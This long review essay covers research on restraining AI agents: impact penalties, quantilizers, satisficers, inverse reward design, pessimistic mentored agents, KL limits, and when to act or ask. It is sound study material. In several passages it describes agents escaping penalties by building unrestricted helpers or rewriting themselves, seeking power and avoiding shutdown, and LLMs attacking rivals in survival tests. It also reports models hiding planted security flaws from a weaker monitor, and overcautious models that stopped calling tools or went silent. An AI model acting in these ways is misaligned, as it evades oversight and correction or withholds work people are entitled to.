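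An agent might also cause fewer side effects by getting better at its job. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested this in SafeLife with agents that had no impact penalty (*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*). They trained two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, then ran each agent through 13,000 episodes of a pattern-building task. An agent passed if it filled enough of the marked area and reached the exit in time. Its side-effect score ranged from 0 if it left the green cells alone to 1 if it destroyed them all.

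| Agent | Pass rate | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.229 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 29.9% | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68.2% | 0.324 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 70.9% | 0.243 |
| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.688 |

The agent with the fewest side effects almost never completed the task, and did so less often than an agent moving at random. More training made the DQN agent much more capable but no safer. The PPO agent did the most damage in episodes where it earned a middling reward, and Burden and colleagues suspect that it only partly knew what to do in those episodes. It did little damage when it earned the full reward, and also when it earned none, perhaps because it was stuck in a loop. Scores varied widely between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

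The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that learned one game from scratch, whereas today's language-model agents start a task with extensive knowledge of what people object to. Much of the later work examined why impact penalties might fail outside a game. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri set three requirements for real-world use. A method should offer guarantees before the agent's first action, work in chaotic surroundings that the agent can only partly observe, and allow large changes when people need them. They argued that none of the three methods they considered, relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, fully met any of these requirements.

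In SafeLife, the agent took 1.1 million steps before the penalty began to affect its training, so the penalty gave no guarantees about its early behaviour. SafeLife is a game, so mistakes made while exploring did no harm, but on a live database such mistakes could be the damage the penalty is supposed to prevent.

### Do human values come back in?

Impact measures were meant to spare designers from listing everything people care about. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans doubt that they can. They describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison, the AI will choose the poison. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, may shut the plant down, and reducing it still leaves the poison with the smaller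 penalty, so someone has to tell the AI which waste is harmful.

The choice of baseline raises the same difficulty, because an agent has to know the purpose of its task to see that it should close the door behind it but not return the vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues object to Krakovna's solution, a reward that continues for as long as the vase stays intact, because an agent that is still receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, so that the agent could undo its other effects but not the consequences of reaching its goal. This requires a task with a clear end point and someone to supply the graph.

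The best reply is that designers can build in some of their values without specifying them all. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned as auxiliary goals in its next job. The penalty would then discourage it from breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment, even if nobody had listed the ways it could do so. People have also arranged most rooms to suit themselves, so leaving things alone is a reasonable first guess at what they want.

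Results from SafeLife partly support this reply, since they show that an arbitrary goal can help but that some arbitrary goals work much better than others. The agent protected green cells without anyone telling it that they mattered. But when Turner and colleagues replaced the learned auxiliary goal with a cruder random one, the random goal greatly reduced side effects in only one of the four tasks.

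The penalty would also apply to welcome changes, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide that the chemical plant's AI happened to find. Schimpf and Fluri are more concerned about emergencies, such as when one AI has to take drastic action to stop another. A reader of their post suggested that the agent could report that it cannot proceed and let a person authorise the large change. That seems adequate for an agent that tidies folders, but less so if the agent's plans are too complicated for its supervisor to understand.

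### What if every action changes everything?

If an agent compares one exact future with another, even driving to the shops may appear to have an enormous impact, because small disturbances in the weather can grow until they alter the forecast for a whole region. Lindner and colleagues argue that a strong penalty would then stop the agent from doing anything. A weaker penalty would let it act, but might not distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

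Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. Suppose the chance of a storm next month is 20% whether the agent drives or stays at home. A storm might strike in one simulated future and not in the other, but the difference in probability is 0. If the agent seeds clouds and raises the chance to 60%, the difference is 0.4, and the penalty can reflect that increase. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea. The approach also becomes less useful as agents get better at prediction, because an agent that could foresee exactly which storm its drive would cause would no longer assign the same 20% chance to both choices.

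Another reply is to measure abilities instead of physical details. A person's ability to put flowers in a vase doesn't depend on where the surrounding air molecules are. SafeLife provides some evidence for this approach. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent there with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting grid. When little changed by itself, this agent often did less damage than the one using attainable utility preservation. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing, while the agent using attainable utility preservation earned more reward and caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent.

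Impact penalties still require predicting delayed effects, and small errors in the agent's knowledge of the world accumulate over a long rollout. Schimpf and Fluri consider this problem worst for the future-task method, which has to simulate the world from the beginning without the agent's actions.

### Could an agent build a helper that escapes the penalty?

Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in what the agent itself can achieve, so an agent able to build other agents might avoid the penalty. Suppose a robot could attain a value of 5 on an auxiliary goal after doing nothing, and 9 after building an obedient helper. Building that helper would incur a penalty of 4. But the robot could instead build a helper that pursues the main task by any means, ignores orders and keeps the robot's own attainable value at exactly 5. The penalty for building this helper would be 0, however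 much it went on to change the world.

The reply is that building such a helper would require very precise engineering. Almost any ordinary helper would make the robot more capable or get in its way, and the penalty applies to both. A long rollout would also include the helper's later actions, which would add to the penalty unless they left every auxiliary goal as achievable as before. The loophole is therefore narrow, but an agent that searches hard for the highest score is the most likely to find it. The gridworld and SafeLife results provide no evidence either way, because those agents could not build another goal-seeking agent.

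### Can anyone set the strength of the penalty?

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a designer would miss the safe range of settings, and SafeLife showed how easily an agent can end up idle. SafeLife's main experiments gradually raised the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.1 during training so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became strong. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

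Overman and Bayati instead adjust λ while the agent works. They compared this with a fixed λ in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step winter run, the fixed-λ agent once waited 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares. The adaptive agent visited 36 squares but harmed 55 animals, compared with 19 for the fixed-λ agent. Across longer runs, both agents caused harm on about 23% of steps, and the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70 while the fixed-λ agent earned 62.

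Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to rare disasters, because it controls an average over many actions.

### Who counts the costs to everyone else?

An agent's own options may be a poor guide to what other people lose. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues count the losses to others directly. In one example, a robot truck driving to a factory leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter those squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning blocks only one goal. The raccoon still has to change its planned path, so Klassen and colleagues also define a stricter score that counts disrupted plans.

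To use this method, the designer has to list the other agents and their possible goals, which again requires some knowledge of what others value. The method also assumes that nobody else acts until the truck has finished.

Small side effects from many agents can add up even when each agent incurs little penalty. Suppose a town has 1,000 parking spaces and 1,000 delivery robots. Each robot takes one space, which hardly affects what it or anyone else can do, but together they leave residents with nowhere to park. A single owner of the fleet could measure the combined effect by comparing the town with every robot running to the town with none, but ten companies with 100 robots each would have to agree on a shared penalty.

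Another agent might cancel the penalty. In the future-task method, a goal earns no extra reward if the imaginary idle agent cannot reach it. Schimpf and Fluri imagine a hostile AI that will wreck the world unless the first agent stops it. In the imaginary world, the first agent is idle, so nobody stops the hostile AI and almost every goal becomes impossible. The extra reward therefore falls to about zero whatever the real agent does, even if it has already saved the real world. From then on, only its task reward guides it. Schimpf and Fluri did not test this experimentally, but it follows from the formula.

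### Why penalties were expected to discourage power-seeking

Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek them even if its designers gave it a harmless task. Turner formalised this idea in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Leaving aside some scaling, he defined an agent's power as how well it could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals.

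The link with attainable utility preservation comes from a simple inequality. For an action a in state s,

| average of [Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)] | ≤ average of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

The left side is how much the action changes the agent's power compared with doing nothing, measured over the auxiliary goals. The right side is the penalty before scaling. So an agent cannot gain power by this measure without a penalty at least as large as the gain. The penalty may also be larger, as when an action makes one goal easier by 3 and another harder by 3. Average power then stays the same, but the average penalty is 3.

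Turner also proved that most goals give an ideal agent a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, which can be switched off or in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a random value from the same range. Being switched off has the highest value a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of these goals favour staying on. With 99 other states, 99% do. Turner proved similar results for much more general environments, and extended them from perfect optimisers to many other ways of making decisions.

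These theorems explain why a penalty on gaining abilities might make an agent easier to switch off. They do not show that a trained system will seek power, because training does not pick goals at random. They also do not show that the penalty will always be enough, because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

Experiments with language models have found no uniform drive to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models never attacked under either prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had as few as six trials.

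*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more controlled test. A model faces the same decision twice, once as a system about to be replaced and once as the proposed replacement. If it treats the drawbacks of switching as serious only in the first role, it is probably favouring its own survival.

### Have impact penalties reached language-model agents?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. Doing so is difficult partly because an agent working with email and company files has no list of states comparable to the grid on which a SafeLife agent could spend a million steps learning an auxiliary goal. Doing nothing may also mean missing a deadline.

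Overman and Bayati come closest to the original idea, but they apply the penalty when choosing actions rather than during training. In their main test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model scored each patch ten times, and the penalty grew as a patch's scores moved away from those of the least thorough patch, which served as the baseline.

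With no penalty, 55% of the chosen patches contained a planted flaw, and 29% of all choices passed the software's tests. With the tolerated rate set at 5%, exactly 5% contained a flaw, but only 14.3% passed. The penalty controlled the risk, but at this setting it eliminated about half of the successful repairs. Always choosing the least thorough patch would have avoided every planted flaw and still passed the tests 12% of the time. In a simpler version of the experiment with the same target, the system deferred in about two-thirds of cases.

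Overman and Bayati also tested the method in text adventure games, where players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. In one game, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, the rate fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. These games have no null action, so they used the option with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They also told the overseers to look for qualities such as honesty and fairness. Both the baseline and the scores that replaced the auxiliary goals therefore depended on human values.

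Other systems also guard against irreversible changes but don't use auxiliary goals. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an agent's tool calls are and blocks those that are hard to reverse. An action keeps its full score if it has an exact inverse, loses part of it if it can only be compensated for, and scores zero if it permanently uses something up.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an action that can't be exactly reversed, a better model or prompt can't remove the work of repairing it. It proposes changing the tools instead, for example by adding ways to reverse an operation or by delaying the irreversible steps. An impact penalty could still help before the agent acts, by leading it to choose a different action.

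Training has received less attention. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) write in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that the question of side effects in language-model agents "has mostly been asked at evaluation time". They trained small models on examples of careful tool use, such as asking before deleting an event or sending an email. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Also training it to avoid bad actions brought no further improvement. This suggests that discouraging bad actions may not be enough, although the study did not test an impact penalty, which would score every action the agent tried.

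The caution carried over only partly to new tools. The models tended to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, and labelling the unfamiliar tools by their effects helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that a model could become too cautious. Widely used training data contained so many stock refusals that one small model largely stopped calling tools, and its accuracy on a standard test fell from 88% to 31.4%. Removing those refusals from the data raised it to 84.8%.

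## Can an agent be built to optimise less, or to defer when it is unsure?

Some designs restrain an agent by changing how it chooses between plans, without measuring its impact. Some of these have the agent settle for less than the highest-scoring plan it could find. Others have it avoid plans it can't judge and defer to a person who can.

### Settling for a good enough plan

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level, like the broomstick that accepts a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It has no preference among the plans that reach that level, so its choice depends on something else, such as the order in which its search finds them. The search can easily find a drastic plan early if that plan is simple to describe.

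Armstrong's 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips, which can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A reader noticed that this agent would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number, ten, is above its target. The designer can make that gamble almost worthless by counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average. But an agent that maximises this capped score has the same problem as the original broomstick, since it always gains a little by counting its paperclips once more.

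### Picking at random from the better human plans

In 2015 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed using human behaviour to choose among the plans that a satisficer would accept. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of possible plans weighted by, for instance, how likely a trusted person is to carry out each one. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks at random, using the same weights, from the top fraction q of the distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards 0, it ends up picking the highest-scoring plan that the person might conceivably try.

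Suppose the person's plans cause serious harm 1 time in 10,000, and q = 0.1. Out of 10,000 typical plans, the quantilizer keeps the 1,000 with the best scores. If the one harmful plan scores badly, it drops out. If it scores well, it is now one plan in 1,000, so the risk has risen tenfold and can rise no further. A maximiser would choose the harmful plan every time if it happened to score highest. In general, if D(a) is the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

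Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

and the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level. Nobody has to define harm for this to hold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that keep costs down in this way.

A rough quantilizer is easy to build. A comment on *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, suggests drawing several outputs from a trusted language model and keeping the one with the highest score. With ten outputs, the chance that any is harmful is at most ten times the base rate, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

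The limit is weaker for hard tasks. If only one human plan in a million would solve a problem in chemistry, q has to be about a millionth for the quantilizer to have much chance of solving it. Multiplying a base harm rate of 1 in 10,000 by a million gives a limit of 100, which rules nothing out because the rate can't exceed 1. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* considers also discarding the best plans, in case the disasters are concentrated there. One commenter accepts this for stacking blocks, where a plan better than 99% of the others is good enough, but doubts that it would work for more ambitious tasks.

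Quantilizing can also fail on long tasks if the agent does it one step at a time. Suppose a harmful plan has four steps and a person would take each with probability 1 in 10, so the whole plan has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. If each step scores highest when the agent reaches it, an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 will take all four with certainty. Ranking complete policies and sampling only once avoids this problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for this in Markov decision processes and shows that the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

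*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when limited harm leads to good results. It divides an agent's true performance into the reward its designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. In Taylor's original setting, according to *When to use quantilization*, the hidden part can only make things worse. The quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected written reward minus k/q, where k is an upper bound on the average hidden loss in the human demonstrations, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

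That guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be a large benefit. Suppose half the demonstrations carry a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half. In this setting, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also ran tests in three games with deliberately flawed rewards. A car earned reward for being far to the right rather than for heading to the finish line, a one-legged robot earned it for leaning forward rather than for hopping, and a pinball player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited all three flaws, with the robot leaning forward until it fell over, and quantilizers outperformed them in every game. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer also hopped much better than an imitator, but quantilizers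 did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

### Aiming for a target from both sides

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based agents, which aim to keep the expected total of some quantity within a given range instead of maximising it. Exceeding the range counts as a failure, as does falling short. Before each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach afterwards. It then chooses an action that keeps the target within reach and adjusts the target for the next step.

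Suppose a broomstick should deliver about 50 litres of water. If it starts with a bucket, it can still finish anywhere between 0 and 60 litres, and if it opens the water main, anywhere between 40 and 500. Both ranges include 50, so it can choose between these first steps on other grounds, such as which is more predictable or disturbs less, and still meet its target. A maximiser rarely has that freedom, because usually only one plan is best. The designer needs to add a criterion like these, because the target alone doesn't rule out the water main, or even a coin toss between no water and 100 litres, which also has an expected total of 50. Heitzig and colleagues proved that their method meets its target in finite worlds that never return to an earlier state, given a correct model of the world.

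### Treating the reward as a clue

Mild optimisation limits the damage from a bad score without inferring what the designer meant by it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the score as evidence of what the designer meant. For example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Her reward function is a good guide to what she wants on those maps, but it gives no information about what she wants the robot to do around lava.

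The robot assumes that Alice was reasonably good at her job:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the training maps)

A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is more skilled at writing rewards. The robot then works backwards from the reward she wrote to the probability of each possible true reward. The training maps had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer either, even though Alice wrote the one that ignores lava.

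A robot that is uncertain about its reward can still act carelessly. If a square of lava is equally likely to have a reward of −10, 0 or +10, its expected reward is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across it whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of possible rewards and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward. The lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round it.

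Identifying the worst case requires a common reference point for the candidate reward functions, though, because the zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary. The choice of reference point determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If every candidate gives the starting position the same value, a robot that is very unsure about everything else stays where it is. In the researchers' tests, using the typical features of the training maps as the reference point worked better, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

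The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. In a harder version it had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each square, and it still did much better than a robot that took the reward literally. It struggled more when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had already labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward based on the raw measurements that matched the behaviour planned from those labels, and work out how unsure to be about that reward. The method also works only if the rewards it considers include one close to the true reward.

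The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would steer round a giant pot of gold. They expected the solution to be for the robot to ask the designer, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with worst-case planning.

### Assuming the worst and calling a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent has many world-models, each a full hypothesis about what its actions lead to, and updates their probabilities as it learns. A number β (unrelated to Alice's β) sets how much of the total probability the agent must take into account.

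Suppose the three most probable models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. At β = 0.95, the agent has to consider all three, since the first two cover only 90% of its belief. Plan A would earn 0.9 in the two likelier models and 0.1 in the third, while plan B would earn 0.5 in all of them. Plan A is much better on average, but its worst case is 0.1, so the agent picks B. At β = 0.8, it can ignore the third model, so it picks A.

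Such a pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, possibly a person, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples from its beliefs to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

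Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor may. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model of the world. To see what c is, imagine a twin of that model, identical until the event occurs, after which the reward is zero for ever. The agent gave this twin c times the probability of the true model.

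The proof relies on the twin, a model in which causing the event is worth nothing. The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier evidence can count against the twin. A sufficiently pessimistic agent has to keep taking the twin seriously, so it avoids causing the event and does something else, or defers if every option looks that bad.

"Sufficiently pessimistic" can mean a β very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but if they don't, they can't calculate c and have to guess how close to 1 to set β. Practice under the mentor's control beforehand would help by raising the agent's confidence in the true model.

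The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the real reward never falls to zero, and that a program could recognise the event within the computing limits set for the models. The performance results also require the mentor's policy to be among those the agent considers, and they don't guarantee how quickly the agent will match its mentor. Nobody can run the agent outside very simple worlds, because it would have to keep track of too many models.

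Still, this form of restraint is unusually broad because it covers omissions as well as actions. If the mentor has always paid the wages on Friday, the agent has the same reason to avoid missing a payment as it has to avoid an unprecedented action. The agent also does more than copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to favour the better one. It avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones, but it stops avoiding a good event once the mentor has brought it about.

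### Staying close to a model of people

Developers of language models already use a related restraint. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the natural logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to produce a given output, averaged over the new model's outputs. The unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn something the original model does once in 22,000 times into a certainty, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

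*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that this penalty and quantilization belong to one mathematical family. An agent that trades its score s against KL divergence, with a penalty of strength γ, chooses plan x with probability proportional to

D(x) × e^(s(x)/γ)

If the harmful plan has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and scores 10γ more than all the others, its weight is multiplied by about 22,000, and the agent chooses it 69% of the time. At the other end of the family, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. That gives a quantilizer, which at q = 0.1 would choose the plan at most 0.1% of the time, however well it scored.

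Both restraints depend on a safe base distribution, but in practice that distribution is only a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters. A well-calibrated imitator is uncertain what people would do in a situation it has never seen them face, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit that probability.

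Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. For each hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. No data from before the event can count against this second hypothesis, and its program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays limited to roughly the length of the extra program, however long it continues. The hypothesis that allows this is very similar to the irrefutable one that restrains Cohen and Hutter's pessimist.

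More human data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that, as the data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward for how positive the student's replies sounded, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything, and staying silent after that used almost none. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

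Hardly one human teacher in 22,000 would respond to "I didn't want to bother you" by repeatedly saying nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can adopt simple, inhuman behaviour without departing far from an imitator. It did not test whether the best strategies for gaining reward are simple, which the theorem also assumes, and silence is far from catastrophic. However, the agent did fail by not acting, and a restraint meant to prevent excess caused that failure.

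Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives, and it asks for help with whatever probability is left over:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leave it for later | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
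| Delete the inbox | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.22 |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would. Requiring an agent to stay close to the imitator is then at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person, so an agent with any finite KL budget can't delete the inbox if the person never would. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computing. A handful of separately trained models might work, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

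### Would the restraint last?

A mild agent may not stay mild. Armstrong's 2011 essay argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, and rewriting a few lines of code may be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

A reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips who is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. She knows she would take the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as one.

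The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the nine and leave her code alone, but she would then already be acting as a maximiser. Other readers objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. That is true, but it also has no reason not to change, and the same indifference lets a satisficer choose a drastic plan. One reader proposed a score of 1 for between eight and eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise, which would make a paperclip maximiser useless to the agent. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded goal.

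MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If trusted people almost never build one, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely build one either. The strength of this safeguard depends on what those people do, because hardly anyone launches a powerful optimiser while tidying a kitchen, but software engineers do so as part of their job.

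Turner's work suggests that satisficers may seek power even if they never rewrite themselves. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends his theorems to agents whose choices can be redirected by changing their goals, whether or not they maximise. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other states, and the values 10, 9, 2 and 1 are assigned to the four states at random. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 picks at random between the two best states. Being switched off is one of those two half the time, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it accepts shutdown in a quarter of cases, the same proportion as a maximiser.

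A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does the same if its base distribution gives all four states equal weight. Both this paper and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* assume equal weights for quantilizers, which removes the feature meant to make the design safe. If the base distribution instead comes from people who accept shutdown 97% of the time, the same quantilizer avoids shutdown in at most 3%/0.5 = 6% of cases.

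*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, argues instead that capable agents would restrain themselves without being designed to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design*, has warned that an optimiser will often push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. The essay counters that this is likely only if the agent knows its world perfectly. A paperclip maximiser that might be wrong about physics, or about hostile rivals in space, has good reason to learn more before it does anything irreversible.

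The essay concedes that this may not help people much. An AI could store human DNA and proceed as if extinction were reversible. Weaker systems might not think far enough ahead to be careful, and carefulness may depend on how heavily training discounts the future. One reader added that investigating distant threats could require an agent to build a telescope from much of the Earth's resources and to ensure that nobody switched the agent off in the meantime. Another expected a single reckless agent to outcompete cautious ones.

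This kind of caution protects what the agent may need for its own goal. It resembles attainable utility preservation without the auxiliary goals. A coding agent might well back up its own work before a risky step but have no reason to spare a colleague's folder that it will never use.

A further reply to the essay proposed limiting the scope of the agent's goals by dividing large jobs into short sessions and wiping its memory after each one. Reliable web services already work this way because errors tend to build up in stored data. Another reader doubted that such limits would last if agents with longer time horizons proved more capable.

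## When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

Doing nothing is often unsafe, though many designs for cautious agents treat it as the safe choice. If a driverless car is unsure what to do and stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the driver behind may hit it. An agent moving a customer database to a new layout may stop with half the records converted, so that neither the old program nor the new one can read them all. If a monitoring agent ignores an alarm that a shop's disk is filling up, the disk can be full a few hours later, leaving the shop unable to take orders.

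The consequences of doing nothing depend on what is already under way, whereas a safe fallback is a response the designer has prepared for when the agent can't continue. A self-driving car can pull onto the hard shoulder and call for help. A database can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interrupted migration leaves the old layout intact. A monitoring agent can page the engineer on duty, then a second engineer if the first doesn't answer within five minutes. Some of these fallbacks need permissions that the main task doesn't, such as permission to page staff at night.

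Waiting for a person can be unsafe too. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

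Waymo eventually fell back on directing the cars to pull over and park. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

### The cost of a wrong guess and the cost of a question

A small calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose an agent has probability p of having read a request correctly. Acting on the right reading brings a benefit B, acting on the wrong one causes a loss L, and asking costs k in the principal's time and attention. If the agent acts at once, it can expect pB − (1 − p)L. If it asks, it learns the right reading and ends up with B − k. Acting beats asking when

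(1 − p)(B + L) < k

The left side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by its full cost, which includes the benefit the agent failed to deliver as well as the damage. With p = 0.95, B = 10 and k = 1, the expected values are:

| Loss if wrong (L) | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.25 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.5 | 9 | 0 |

So the agent should ask once L exceeds 10. If it could not ask, acting would be better than doing nothing as long as L was below 190.

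The calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly and that nothing else is delayed while the agent waits. If the person is right with probability r and the agent always follows the answer, asking is worthwhile only if (r − p)(B + L) is greater than k. If the person is right 97% of the time, the agent should ask only when L exceeds 40. If the person is no more reliable than the agent, asking is never worthwhile.

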